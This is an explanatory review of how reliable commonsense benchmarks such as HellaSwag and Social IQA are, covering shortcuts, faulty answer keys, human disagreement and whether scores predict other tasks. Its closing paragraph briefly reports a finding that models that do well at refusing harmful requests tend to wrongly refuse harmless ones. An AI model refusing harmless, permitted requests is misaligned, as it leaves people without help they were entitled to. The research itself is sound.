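One of the two remedies Chizhov and colleagues propose is BenCheck, a way to repeat their checks on other benchmarks before anyone relies on the scores. The checks cover grammatical errors in the question, the right answer and the distractors, and how a model's score changes when the question is missing. On PIQA and Global PIQA, Gemma 3 12B did better on items with grammatical errors in the distractors, so the problem is not confined to machine-written endings. On WinoGrande, all the errors were in the questions, and they made the items harder.

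The other remedy, GoldenSwag, keeps 1,525 HellaSwag items, 15% of the validation set. Chizhov and colleagues dropped items with bad grammar, a nonsensical question or correct answer, a doubtful answer key, or more than one good answer. They also dropped items whose options differed greatly in length and items that at least seven of their ten models answered correctly without seeing the question.

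On GoldenSwag, the smaller models scored below chance when they weren't shown the question. This is weaker evidence that the filtering worked than it seems, because Chizhov and colleagues tested the same models they had used to choose the items. If the questions that a group of models can guess are removed, those models will guess badly on the rest. A fairer test would use models that had no part in the selection.

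Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, provide one. BenchMarker is a toolkit that uses language models to check each item of a benchmark for three faults:

- To detect contamination, it searches the web for the question and its answer and asks whether the item appears there almost word for word.
- To detect shortcuts, it has GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer from the options alone and guess the question. It reports a shortcut only if they find the right answer but their guess has a different meaning from the real question.
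- To detect writing errors, it applies 19 rules that educators use for exam questions, such as making distractors plausible and having one right answer.

The second check considerably reduces the number of items that count as shortcuts on some benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the models got 83% right from the options alone, but only 6% of the items counted as shortcuts because the models had usually guessed the question. On HellaSwag, 31% of the items still counted. These figures are uncertain because a model's stated guess need not be the reason for its choice, and because 47% of the TruthfulQA items are online, so some of the correct guesses there may come from memory.

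When Balepur and colleagues ran BenchMarker on GoldenSwag, shortcuts were no rarer than in HellaSwag:

| Check | HellaSwag | GoldenSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Items with a shortcut | 31% | 34% |
| Items with more than one right answer | 18% | 4% |
| Items where the options differ noticeably in length | 52% | 43% |
| Items where the options do not fit the question grammatically | 68% | 79% |
| Average share of the 19 writing rules broken | 42% | 44% |
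| Average accuracy of ten models | 78% | 84% |

With samples of up to 1,000 items, the difference between 31% and 34% could easily be due to chance. GoldenSwag fixed the doubtful answers and reduced the length differences, but models stronger than those used to select its items could still use the shortcuts. HellaSwag's distractors had failed in the same way when models improved on BERT. The figures for writing errors deserve less weight because the rules come from student exams. Every HellaSwag item breaks at least two of them, but one rule is to ask the question directly, which an unfinished story can't do. Whether GoldenSwag scores predict performance on other tasks any better is a separate question.

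Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger suggest that benchmark makers should produce right and wrong answers by the same method. HellaSwag's makers used different methods, so its right and wrong endings were almost bound to differ in style. Balepur and colleagues also suggest that evaluators publish the options-only score next to the ordinary one. This requires only one more run of the test, and evaluators can repeat it for each new model, whereas a filtered dataset keeps the distractors that fooled an older model.

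## Faulty answer keys and disagreement about what is common sense

A test that forces models to read the question can still mark good answers wrong. The usual scoring depends on the answer key being right and every item having one best answer. When either condition fails, a good model tends to lose points for reasons unrelated to common sense. Weak distractors, like those in HellaSwag, instead raise its score. The problem grows as models improve, because faulty items account for a larger share of their remaining errors.

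### Wrong keys, several good answers and real disagreement

The simplest fault is an answer key that contradicts the question. FauxPas-EAI is a set of 44 short stories, half of which contain a social blunder, with questions about the blunder and what the characters knew. *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2026) reports that one answer in its key names the wrong person as the giver of a gift. Anyone who reads the story can confirm the error and correct the key.

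Changing the keyed answer doesn't help when an item has several good answers. One CommonsenseQA item asks what people might do plenty of when they get together with friends to watch a film. The options include "enjoy stories", "pass time" and "have fun". Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) consider all three acceptable in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*. Whichever one the key records, a model that picks either of the others loses a point for a sensible answer. To fix the item, the benchmark's makers would have to rewrite the options or accept all three.

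On other items, reasonable people disagree about the answer. In a Social IQA item, Ash makes up for failing a test by retaking it, and the question is whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. People may say relieved if they remember dreading a second failure, or proud if they remember the studying, and nothing in the story rules out either answer. Adding that Ash's job depended on the result would favour relief, but it would also change the question.

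Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* also separates grading errors, in which an automatic grader marks a correct answer wrong because of its format, such as "$4.00" when the answer key has "4". Multiple-choice tests mostly avoid these errors.

### Why counts of faulty items differ

In December 2022 Edwin Chen, the founder of the data-labelling company Surge AI, reported errors in 36% of HellaSwag. His reviewers had checked 300 randomly chosen items and found errors in 107, so the sampling error is about five percentage points either way. In one item, men are playing lacrosse. The ending marked correct has them running from side to side and trying to score, with "field" misspelt as "ield". Chen preferred another ending, in which they run around in a field playing lacrosse.

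When Chizhov and colleagues checked HellaSwag with Gemini, it preferred a different ending to the keyed one in only 1.1% of the items and found several correct endings in another 8.0%. These figures look incompatible with Chen's, but the two counts used different definitions of an error:

| Source | What counted as an error | Share of HellaSwag items |
|---|---|---|
| Chizhov and colleagues | An ending other than the keyed one is the best | 1.1% |
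| Chizhov and colleagues | Several endings are correct | 8.0% |
| Balepur and colleagues (BenchMarker) | More than one right answer | 18% |
| Surge AI | An ending as good as the keyed one, or a distractor that a reader can dismiss without the context | 36% |
| Chizhov and colleagues | At least one garbled or incoherent distractor | 85.1% |

Chen counted easily spotted distractors as faults because HellaSwag's makers had set out to prevent them, but these faults don't make the key wrong. Chizhov and colleagues count both these distractors and grammatical errors, and conclude that much more than 36% of HellaSwag is faulty. The first three rows show how often the key marks a good answer wrong.

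Even those rows are uncertain. Gemini's prompt identified the ending marked as correct, which may have made it less likely to disagree. The two human checkers chose the same best ending in only 86 of their 100 items. They agreed even less about which other endings fitted equally well, with an overlap of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Chizhov and colleagues call this judgement largely subjective and left it out of their further analysis. But both they and Chen found more problems in the items based on video captions than in those from WikiHow. Gemini labelled 11.7% of the caption items and 6.2% of the WikiHow items as having several correct endings.

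A rough calculation shows what such rates do to the top of the scale. Suppose Gemini's labels are right and no item is in both of the first two groups. A perfect reader would lose the 1.1% of items with a wrong key. If she chose at random between two equally good endings in the other 8.0%, she would lose half of those as well:

$$100 - 1.1 - \frac{8.0}{2} = 94.9\%.$$

Qwen 2.5 scores 92% and people score 95.6%, a gap that could be due as much to the answer key as to common sense. A model could also score above 94.9% by learning to recognise the style of the human-written ending, which would raise its score on the items that can't be settled by common sense.

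Other benchmarks seem to have similar problems. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), a classifier based on GPT-4o mini marked the question or the options as unclear in 18.4% of CommonsenseQA items, but in only 2.8% of items in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. This is consistent with everyday questions being harder to word unambiguously than academic ones, though the labels were meant only to select items for human review.

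### Social IQA before and after cleaning

In a study by Mousavi and colleagues, two researchers, supervised by a third, reviewed all 1,954 items in the Social IQA development set by hand and marked 576 (29.5%) as flawed. They found problems of form in 85 items, such as duplicates and broken grammar, and problems of meaning in 361, such as an action assigned to the wrong person or a question too vague to have one answer. The other 130 had answers that did not fit how people normally behave.

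They then compared the scores of five models on the full set and on the 1,378 remaining items. The last two columns of this table follow from their published scores and are approximate because of rounding:

| Model | All items | Without flawed items | Flawed items only | Share of the model's errors that fall on flawed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% | 39% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 80% | 49% | 51% |
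| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 79% | 52% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% | 59% | 63% |
| o1 | 80% | 92% | 51% | 72% |

On the full set, o1 seems to fail one question in five, but nearly three quarters of those failures are on items that the reviewers considered flawed, compared with about two fifths for GPT-3. Its 80% score therefore considerably understates its social common sense. Its score on the cleaned set is above the 87% that people got on the development set, but that comparison is unfair because the human figure includes the flawed items.

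Part of the rise in scores may come from how the reviewers found the flaws. Mousavi and colleagues used the models' answers to find them, looking where a model seemed to lose points despite sound reasoning. If a model's error made reviewers more likely to call an item flawed, removing flawed items was bound to raise the scores. Some of the deleted items may have been difficult rather than flawed. Reviewers who judged the items without seeing any model's answers would give a less biased estimate.

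They also examined ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories that test whether a model can track where each character believes an object is. In 100 stories with 600 questions, 50 questions had a wrong key. Unlike most of the Social IQA faults, these could be corrected, because the story determines the answer. About 30% of the responses marked as errors were true but less specific than the key, such as naming the room an object was in instead of the container. After the repairs, GPT-4's score rose from 70% to 85% and o1's from 76% to 86%. These gains reflect both corrected keys and more lenient scoring, so they don't isolate the effect of the wrong keys. Only 4 of the 44 stories in FauxPas-EAI had faults, and removing them changed no model's accuracy by more than two percentage points.

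Removing faulty items doesn't make a test's scores stable. Mousavi and colleagues had GPT-4o reword every remaining Social IQA item five times, and the scores of all five models they tested fluctuated noticeably. They conclude that the scores reflect sensitivity to wording, not reasoning. However, they checked only 15% of the new versions by hand. Social IQA answers often depend on small differences in meaning, so replacing "relieved" with "glad" can change which option is best. Some of the fluctuation may therefore come from faults that the rewording introduced.

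Repairs also do little to change how models rank. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) found that models ranked in largely the same order on most reworked tests, including the filtered Social IQA, as on the originals.

### How much people vary in their judgements

Palta and colleagues looked for doubtful items without relying on a reviewer's opinion. They took 125 items from Social IQA and 125 from CommonsenseQA and showed people a question with only one of its answer options. Each person rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Every option got five ratings, 5,000 in all, and nobody rated two options for the same question. If the answer key marks the most plausible option, that option should have the highest average rating.

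In 22.4% of the items it didn't, with the same rate for both benchmarks. For the item about Ash, the ratings were:

| Option | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

"Proud" was rated highest, but the key has a different answer. The order depends on very few people. If the one person who gave "relieved" a 2 had given it a 5, it would have tied with "proud" at 4.8. Some of these mismatches must therefore be due to chance, so 22.4% is not the rate of wrong keys. Palta and colleagues then inspected all the flagged items and an equal number of others. Ambiguity and options that didn't fit the question were common among the flagged items, while most of the others had no prominent problem. This suggests the ratings can be used to find real faults, despite the noise.

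In the same study, the result also depended on how people were asked. When Palta and colleagues showed other people the whole item and asked for the best answer, the majority's choice matched the key more than 87% of the time. People may agree with the key more often when they see all the options because they can work out what the question writer had in mind. That is a different skill from judging how likely something is, though an examiner may reasonably expect it of a test-taker.

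The doubtful items also affect comparisons between models and people. The percentages below are matches with the key when the whole item is visible:

| | Social IQA, flagged | Social IQA, others | CommonsenseQA, flagged | CommonsenseQA, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.2% | 94.4% | 70.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% | 59.3% | 92.0% |
| Yi 34B | 61.5% | 94.4% | 70.4% | 90.9% |

Yi 34B, an open model available by early 2024, matched people's score on the unflagged Social IQA items but trailed them by almost ten points on the flagged ones. Some drop is expected, because anyone who chooses the most plausible answer to a flagged item will disagree with the key. Each benchmark has fewer than 30 flagged items, so the size of the gap between models and people is uncertain.

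*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) directly measured how much people's labels vary. It used a method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors apply to judges and insurers, who often decide the same case differently. In one experiment, people labelled a small, carefully designed benchmark under laboratory conditions. In the other, crowdworkers marked short sentences from a set of 2,000, such as "He drinks milk", as plausible or implausible.

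An invented example with three people and five sentences shows what they measure (1 means plausible):

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Sentence 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Cleo is generally more willing than Ben to call a sentence plausible. Level noise is the standard deviation of the people's averages, which is 0.16 here and would be zero if everyone had the same average. Pattern noise is variation tied to particular sentences, such as the third and fourth, where these three disagree. A model that labels the sentences 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 scores 100% if Ana's labels are the answer key and 80% if Ben's or Cleo's are.

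The original formula for pattern noise takes the standard deviation of the sentences' average labels, which is 0.49 when everyone agrees that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and the rest are not. Kejriwal and colleagues wanted a measure that is zero under perfect agreement, so they calculated the standard deviation of the labels for each sentence and then the standard deviation of those figures. The result is zero under perfect agreement, but it is also zero if people split exactly in half over every sentence, so a low value does not by itself prove agreement.

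Both experiments found considerable noise, which shifted estimates of human performance by almost 10% in some cases and estimates of ChatGPT's by more than 4%. A different but equally reasonable set of labels could have raised or lowered ChatGPT's score by that much. A lead of two or three points on such a test is therefore weak evidence that one model has more common sense than another, even if the test has enough items to make the usual margin of error small.

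### Measuring how common a belief is

Using an answer key assumes that everyone shares the same common sense. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts tested this assumption in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). They had 2,046 people judge claims from a collection of 4,407. According to Watts's research group, CSSLab, their measure combines how far people agree on a claim with how aware they are that others agree. A belief that nearly everyone holds but thinks is unusual isn't common sense, because nobody could rely on others to know it.

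If a share $p$ of people agree with a claim, its consensus is $c = 2\,|p - 0.5|$, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Its awareness $a$ is the share of people who correctly predict what the majority thinks. The claim's commonsensicality is the geometric mean of the two:

$$m = \sqrt{c \times a}.$$

Take three invented claims:

| Claim | Agree | Predict the majority correctly | $c$ | $a$ | $m$ |
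|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| B | 90% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| C | 60% | 85% | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

Because the two measures are multiplied, a claim has to do well on both. B's score drops a lot because most people don't realise how widely others share it. A benchmark that used the majority answer as its key would record "agree" for all three claims, and a model would lose as much for disagreeing with C as for disagreeing with A.

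Whiting and Watts found the highest scores for plainly worded claims of fact about everyday physical reality. They also measured how much common sense a group shares, defined as the fraction $q$ of claims that a fraction $p$ of people all agree on, and found that it was small. People can largely agree on each claim without sharing a large body of beliefs. For example, if each person independently had a 90% chance of siding with the majority on each of 20 claims, only about 12% of people would do so on all 20 ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$).

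Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, applied the same approach to language models. They first treated each model as a survey respondent, asking it whether it agreed with a claim and whether most people would. On this measure, most of the models scored below the median person. They also used models to simulate groups of respondents, which they call silicon samples. The claims that attracted agreement in the simulated groups only modestly matched those that did in the human group.

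The study also examined which kinds of claims people find commonsensical. Other raters had classified the claims in six ways, such as fact or opinion and literal or figurative. One of the facts is that the Pope leads the Catholic Church, and one of the opinions is that you should never travel with anyone you don't love. Among people, facts scored an average of 9.4 points higher than opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 7.7 to 10.9).

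These results don't transfer directly to benchmarks. Nobody would put that opinion in PIQA with an answer key, for example. The low level of shared belief partly reflects Whiting and Watts's decision to include advice, opinions and figures of speech, which produce more disagreement than questions about vacuum cleaners. For the same reason, a model can do poorly on their measure and still know what happens when someone drops a glass. The measure also rewards agreement with the majority even when the majority is wrong. A model that rejects a popular misconception loses consensus points, although it can still earn awareness points by predicting what most people believe.

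### Different answers in different places

Some disagreement depends on where people live. The raters in Palta and colleagues' study all lived in the United States, spoke English as their main language and had at least an undergraduate degree. Their agreement with a key shows that it suits educated Americans, but it is little evidence that the answer is obvious in Accra, where a child may keep savings in a susu box instead of a piggy bank. An item about where a child keeps coins would need a different key in Ghana than in the United States.

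One response is to write separate items for each place. In *Global PIQA* (2025), Chang, Arnett and colleagues describe a version of PIQA that 335 researchers from 65 countries wrote by hand in 116 language varieties. In the part written separately for each language, more than half of the items refer to local foods, customs or other culturally specific things. Translating the original PIQA would have tested, in other languages, whether models know American household habits.

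The best models did well on average, but accuracy was up to 37 points lower in some languages with little text online. A drop that large leaves a model not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The model may lack knowledge of how people cook or clean where the language is spoken, or it may process the language poorly. Testing it on the same local questions in English would help separate these explanations, if the translation kept the local terms clear.

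Scores for single languages are also hard to compare because the samples are small. The English part that Chizhov and colleagues tested has only 100 items. Gemma 3 12B got 84.6% of them right, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points, so two languages could differ by several points through chance alone. The items are more carefully written than PIQA's, with grammatical errors in 15% of the distractors compared with 34%, but Gemma still scored 80% without seeing the questions.

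Global PIQA has a separate answer key for each language variety, which is much better than one key for the world, but each key still allows only one right answer per item. People who share a language can give different answers depending on their region, religion, age and income, and the local contributors who wrote the items may not be typical of the speakers they represent.

### What a single key can represent

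Defenders of commonsense benchmarks can reply that these problems affect only a minority of items. Hardly anyone thinks that Alex, after spilling her food, will want to run around in the mess. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, "it" means the trophy, and a person who says otherwise has misread the sentence. In Palta and colleagues' sample, the keyed answer was also the one people rated most plausible in 77.6% of items, and Whiting and Watts found the most agreement on the sort of physical facts that many benchmarks test. Human disagreement about travel companions would be a poor excuse for a model that failed items like these.

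This reply is right about items with near-universal agreement, which need only a single key. But a published score mixes these items with the rest, and the usual human scores don't separate them. The HellaSwag and PIQA human scores are also based on majority votes, which can hide a lot of disagreement. If five people each had an 81% chance of matching the key on every item, independently of one another, their majority would match it about 95% of the time. Real disagreement tends to be concentrated on particular items, so the actual gap between individual and majority scores is probably smaller. Still, a human score near 95% does not show that 95% of individuals' answers match the key.

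An answer key records only which answer the benchmark's makers accepted. It leaves out how many people would choose that answer, how close the runner-up was, and which people the makers asked. Benchmark makers could provide this information by collecting answers from, say, 20 people per item and releasing all of them. Evaluators could then report accuracy separately for items on which at least 95% of those people agree.

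Deleting the contested items would take less work, but it would change what the test covers. Questions about feelings and motives would probably be deleted at a higher rate than questions about objects. A good deal of everyday judgement involves situations in which people react differently. Someone might guess that Ash is relieved or proud, for example, and ask before deciding which.

To test that, evaluators can keep the contested items and compare a model's probabilities with the spread of human answers. If a share $h_i$ of people choose option $i$ and the model gives it probability $q_i$, a standard score is

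$$S = \sum_i h_i \log q_i,$$

which is highest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares. Suppose 45% of people say Ash will be relieved, 45% proud and 10% accomplished. A model that gives those same probabilities scores −0.95. One that puts 98% on "relieved" and 1% on each of the others scores −2.54, even though ordinary accuracy would give it full marks if "relieved" were the key. This score rewards a model for knowing that opinion is divided. It depends heavily on whose answers supply the shares, and it still can't show whether the model worked out how Ash might feel or had learned how often each word follows a story about passing a test.

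## Whether benchmark scores predict performance on other tasks

A test with faulty items can still be useful if its scores predict something people care about. Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts performance on other tasks that should need the same ability. Researchers can study it without first deciding which items are faulty, and evidence that a benchmark predicted well would be a strong reply to many of the criticisms discussed so far.

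### What a prediction can support

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) points out that an employer who tests applicants with blocks cares whether the scores predict job performance, not how well the applicants handle blocks. A correlation between scores and job performance is all the evidence he needs. He would need more if he claimed that the test measured a particular ability.

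In their main example, a test's scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That figure fully describes how well the test predicts sweating. But if someone says the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also take failure badly. Researchers can decide between these explanations only by looking at other correlations, such as the one between test scores and reactions to electric shocks.

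The main alternative explanation for a correlation between language models' scores on two tests is general model quality. A bigger model with better training data does better on most tests, so the scores can correlate strongly even if the tests have nothing specific in common.

A score has incremental validity if it improves on a prediction that people could already make from other information. In *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, Hunsley and Meyer (2003) trace the idea to Lee Sechrest, who argued in 1963 that a psychological test for practical use must predict better than easily obtained data, such as a brief case history. For a language model, such data include its size, release date and scores on general tests.

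Discriminant validity means that tests with different labels measure different things. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, warn that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests meant to measure something else. Their classic case is a social intelligence test that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. In the data they reprint, three parts of the test correlate at 0.28 on average with one another, but at 0.33 with parts of a general mental alertness test that use a different type of task. These correlations therefore gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

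### A rank correlation by hand

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, so researchers usually check whether two tests put models in the same order. Take five invented models:

| Model | Parameters | Benchmark score (rank) | Task score (rank) | Rank difference $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 billion | 86% (1) | 71% (2) | −1 | 1 |
| B | 30 billion | 84% (2) | 74% (1) | 1 | 1 |
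| C | 8 billion | 74% (4) | 66% (3) | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3 billion | 77% (3) | 60% (4) | −1 | 1 |
| E | 1 billion | 62% (5) | 52% (5) | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ models without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8.$$

It is 1 when the two orders are the same, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. So 0.8 looks like good evidence that the benchmark predicts the task. (Five models are very few, though. Eight of the 120 possible orders give 0.8 or more, so unrelated tests would do this about one time in 15.)

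Now compare both columns with the models' sizes. The benchmark order differs from the size order only in that C and D swap places, which gives a correlation of 0.9. The task order differs only in A and B, which also gives 0.9. A partial correlation estimates what is left between the benchmark ($x$) and the task ($y$) after removing what size ($z$) explains:

$$\rho_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{\rho_{xy} - \rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}} = \frac{0.8 - 0.9 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.81} \approx -0.05.$$

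We would expect a correlation of about 0.81 from model size alone, so the benchmark scores add no information about performance on the task beyond the parameter counts.

A benchmark can measure common sense even if its scores correlate only weakly with performance on other tasks after controlling for model size. If larger models have more common sense, controlling for size also removes some of the differences in common sense between models. A partial correlation is a fair test of whether a score adds information beyond model size, but it can understate how well the score measures common sense.

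In real data, larger models do tend to perform better. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an analysis of 29 models in which the most important factor, labelled comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Developers of the strongest models mostly keep their sizes secret, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. He analysed the 96 entries on a July 2026 leaderboard that had scores on all 12 of its main benchmarks, which covered professional tasks, academic knowledge, coding and similar skills. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. None of the 12 was a commonsense benchmark, but the result shows that general quality is still a serious rival explanation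 for current models.

### Early tests of transfer between benchmarks

Before anyone compared commonsense benchmarks with other tasks, researchers asked whether success on one benchmark carried over to another. Shen and Kejriwal (2023), in *An experimental study measuring the generalization of fine‐tuned language representation models*, argue that it generally should, because all the benchmarks are supposed to measure common sense.

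An earlier paper by the same researchers gives detailed results. Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on one of five benchmarks and then tested it on the other four. Besides HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQA, they used aNLI, which asks for the best explanation of two observations, and CycIC, a mixed set of everyday questions. In all 20 combinations, RoBERTa did worse than when it had trained on the benchmark in question. The results for the version trained on HellaSwag were:

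| Tested on | Chance | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on HellaSwag | Share of the above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 78% |
| aNLI | 50% | 81.9% | 68.1% | 57% |
| Social IQA | 33.3% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 42% |
| CycIC | 20% | 81.1% | 35.1% | 25% |

The last column is calculated from Kejriwal and Shen's figures. They reported the loss instead as a share of the whole score, which is 33% for Social IQA and 7.5% for PIQA. That measure makes the loss on PIQA look small, because a model that fell to random guessing there would lose only 34% of its score.

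The researchers concluded that RoBERTa generalised poorly and had probably learned biases in the individual datasets. This is plausible, because a model fine-tuned on thousands of items can easily learn their artifacts. But the question format also changed each time, which can lower scores even when a model doesn't lack common sense. RoBERTa stayed above chance in every combination, so some of what it learned was useful on other datasets.

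Evaluators now mostly test models without fine-tuning them on a benchmark, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. In *The Generalization and Robustness of Transformer-Based Language Models on Commonsense Reasoning*, Shen (2024) notes that the group had been unable to check whether the findings held for GPT-type models.

### Twenty-three models on eight other tasks

In 2026, Gevers and Daelemans ran a much broader test on 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from six families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Pythia and OPT). They evaluated each model on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and PIQA, and on a revised version of each: the paraphrased WinoWhat, the filtered GoldenSwag, Mousavi and colleagues' cleaned Social IQA, and a reworded PIQA.

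The models also took three control tests meant to capture general quality. These were grammar questions from a test called BLiMP, the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and questions on algebra, logic and university mathematics from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. Finally, there were eight downstream tasks, the ones that the benchmarks were supposed to predict:

| Group | Task | What the model has to work out | Items (approx.) |
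|---|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional | CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 |
| | SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm someone is using | 100 |
| | False Beliefs | What someone with outdated information believes | 192 |
| Pragmatic (meaning beyond the literal words) | Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 |
| | Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 |
| | Implicature | What a speaker implies without saying it | 121 |
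| Events and physical plausibility | TimeDial | Which time expression fits a conversation | 60 |
| | TRIP | Which sequence of physical events is possible | 100 |

The evaluation used average log-likelihood for all scoring so that differences in procedure would not affect the comparison. On four tasks where the same labels recur, it also corrected for the probability the model assigned to each label without the text.

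The revised benchmarks mostly ranked the models in the same order as the originals, and they did not predict performance on the other tasks systematically better. This makes sense if a faulty item lowers most models' scores by about the same amount, because removing it then changes the scores but not the order. Revising a benchmark can still make its scores easier to interpret, but these results do not show that it makes them more useful for choosing a model.

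WinoWhat, the exception on rankings, was also a worse predictor. It correlated with False Beliefs at only 0.35, while WinoGrande correlated at 0.88. These figures do not show that WinoGrande is the better measure of common sense. Cronbach and Meehl say that when two tests correlate less than expected, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of what they both measure. A high correlation can also come from a flaw that the two tests share.

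Comparing eight benchmark versions with eight tasks gives 64 correlations, about three of which would look significant at the 5% level by chance. Gevers and Daelemans therefore used a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of comparisons. Under this threshold, they found significant positive correlations mainly with False Beliefs and TRIP, and also with SARC7 when they measured plain accuracy. They found none with CEI, Presupposition, TimeDial or Indirect Requests.

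Models that did better on the commonsense benchmarks tended to do worse on Implicature. The pattern appeared mainly in macro-F1, which gives each answer category equal weight so that a model can't do well by always choosing the most common label. The negative correlations are hard to explain if both tests measure the same ability, but they may partly reflect label preferences that the correction failed to remove.

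These benchmarks would have been little help in choosing a model for the eight tasks. PIQA scores had the highest average correlation with accuracy on those tasks, at only 0.38. A model's rank on a benchmark typically differed from its rank on a task by about six places, compared with an average of 7.7 if the 23 models were ranked at random. On average, only about one of the top three models on a benchmark was also in the top three on a task.

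### Separating common sense from general quality

Gevers and Daelemans next calculated partial correlations, controlling for size, model family and the control tests. They converted the scores to ranks, removed the part of each ranking that these three factors could explain, and correlated what was left. No partial correlation was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

This is weak evidence against the benchmarks because the analysis covers only 23 models and controls for many variables. With that few models and that many controls, a partial correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant even before the correction. The partial correlation between HellaSwag and TRIP remained large but did not pass the threshold, so the analysis could easily have missed a real relationship.

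They also tested whether commonsense scores help predict how models from a new family will perform. For each of the six families, they fitted a regression to the other five and used it to predict the task scores of the models left out. One version of the regression used only size and the control tests, and others added the average commonsense scores. They measured success with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

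| Task and measure | $R^2$ with size and controls | Best $R^2$ with commonsense scores added |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs, accuracy | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| False Beliefs, macro-F1 | −0.42 | 0.27 |
| TRIP, accuracy | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| TRIP, macro-F1 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

The middle column comes from the published gains. Commonsense scores clearly improved the predictions for these two tasks. The predictions for Presupposition were also better than guessing the average, but by a smaller margin (0.24 for accuracy and 0.08 for macro-F1). For Implicature, Indirect Requests and TimeDial, the predictions were better than guessing the average on only one of the two measures, and for CEI and SARC7 they were better on neither.

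The gains are good evidence that the commonsense benchmarks contain information the control tests lack, but it is less clear that this information is about common sense. On False Beliefs, the regression without commonsense scores was worse than guessing the average, so it was an easy baseline to beat. The control tests may also have been poor measures of general quality. The smaller models probably scored close to chance on university mathematics and GPQA-Diamond, so the differences between their scores would be mostly noise. An easier general test, such as reading comprehension, might have accounted for some of the gain.

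Differences between families may also explain why this analysis found gains when the partial correlations were not significant. The partial correlations controlled for those differences, but the predictions for unseen families could still benefit from them. Nine of the 23 models are OPT and Pythia models from 2022 and 2023 that were not trained to follow instructions, while the other 14 are instruction-tuned models from 2024. If two tests both ranked all 14 newer models above all nine older ones but ordered the models within each group at random, their expected correlation would be about 0.72. A commonsense score could therefore improve predictions largely by showing which families were better trained.

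### Whether social tests predict social tasks

If Social IQA measures social common sense and PIQA measures physical common sense, each should predict tasks in its own area better than the other does. Gevers and Daelemans found little sign of this. Overall, benchmarks correlated more weakly with tasks from their own area than with tasks from other areas. The physical and event group came closest to the expected pattern, though not consistently. The benchmark that correlated strongly with False Beliefs was WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

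The four original benchmarks ranked the models almost identically, with an average correlation of about 0.92. This agreement would be expected if all four measured a single general common sense, but also if they measured the models' general quality. It does not support separate claims about social and physical reasoning. Thorndike's data on social intelligence raised a similar problem.

Other benchmark labels have the same weakness. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and found that reasoning tests often correlated as strongly with knowledge tests as with other reasoning tests. Their method can detect differences between kinds of test, since it clearly separated tests of whether models refuse harmful requests from tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on one of these two kinds tended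 to do badly on the other.

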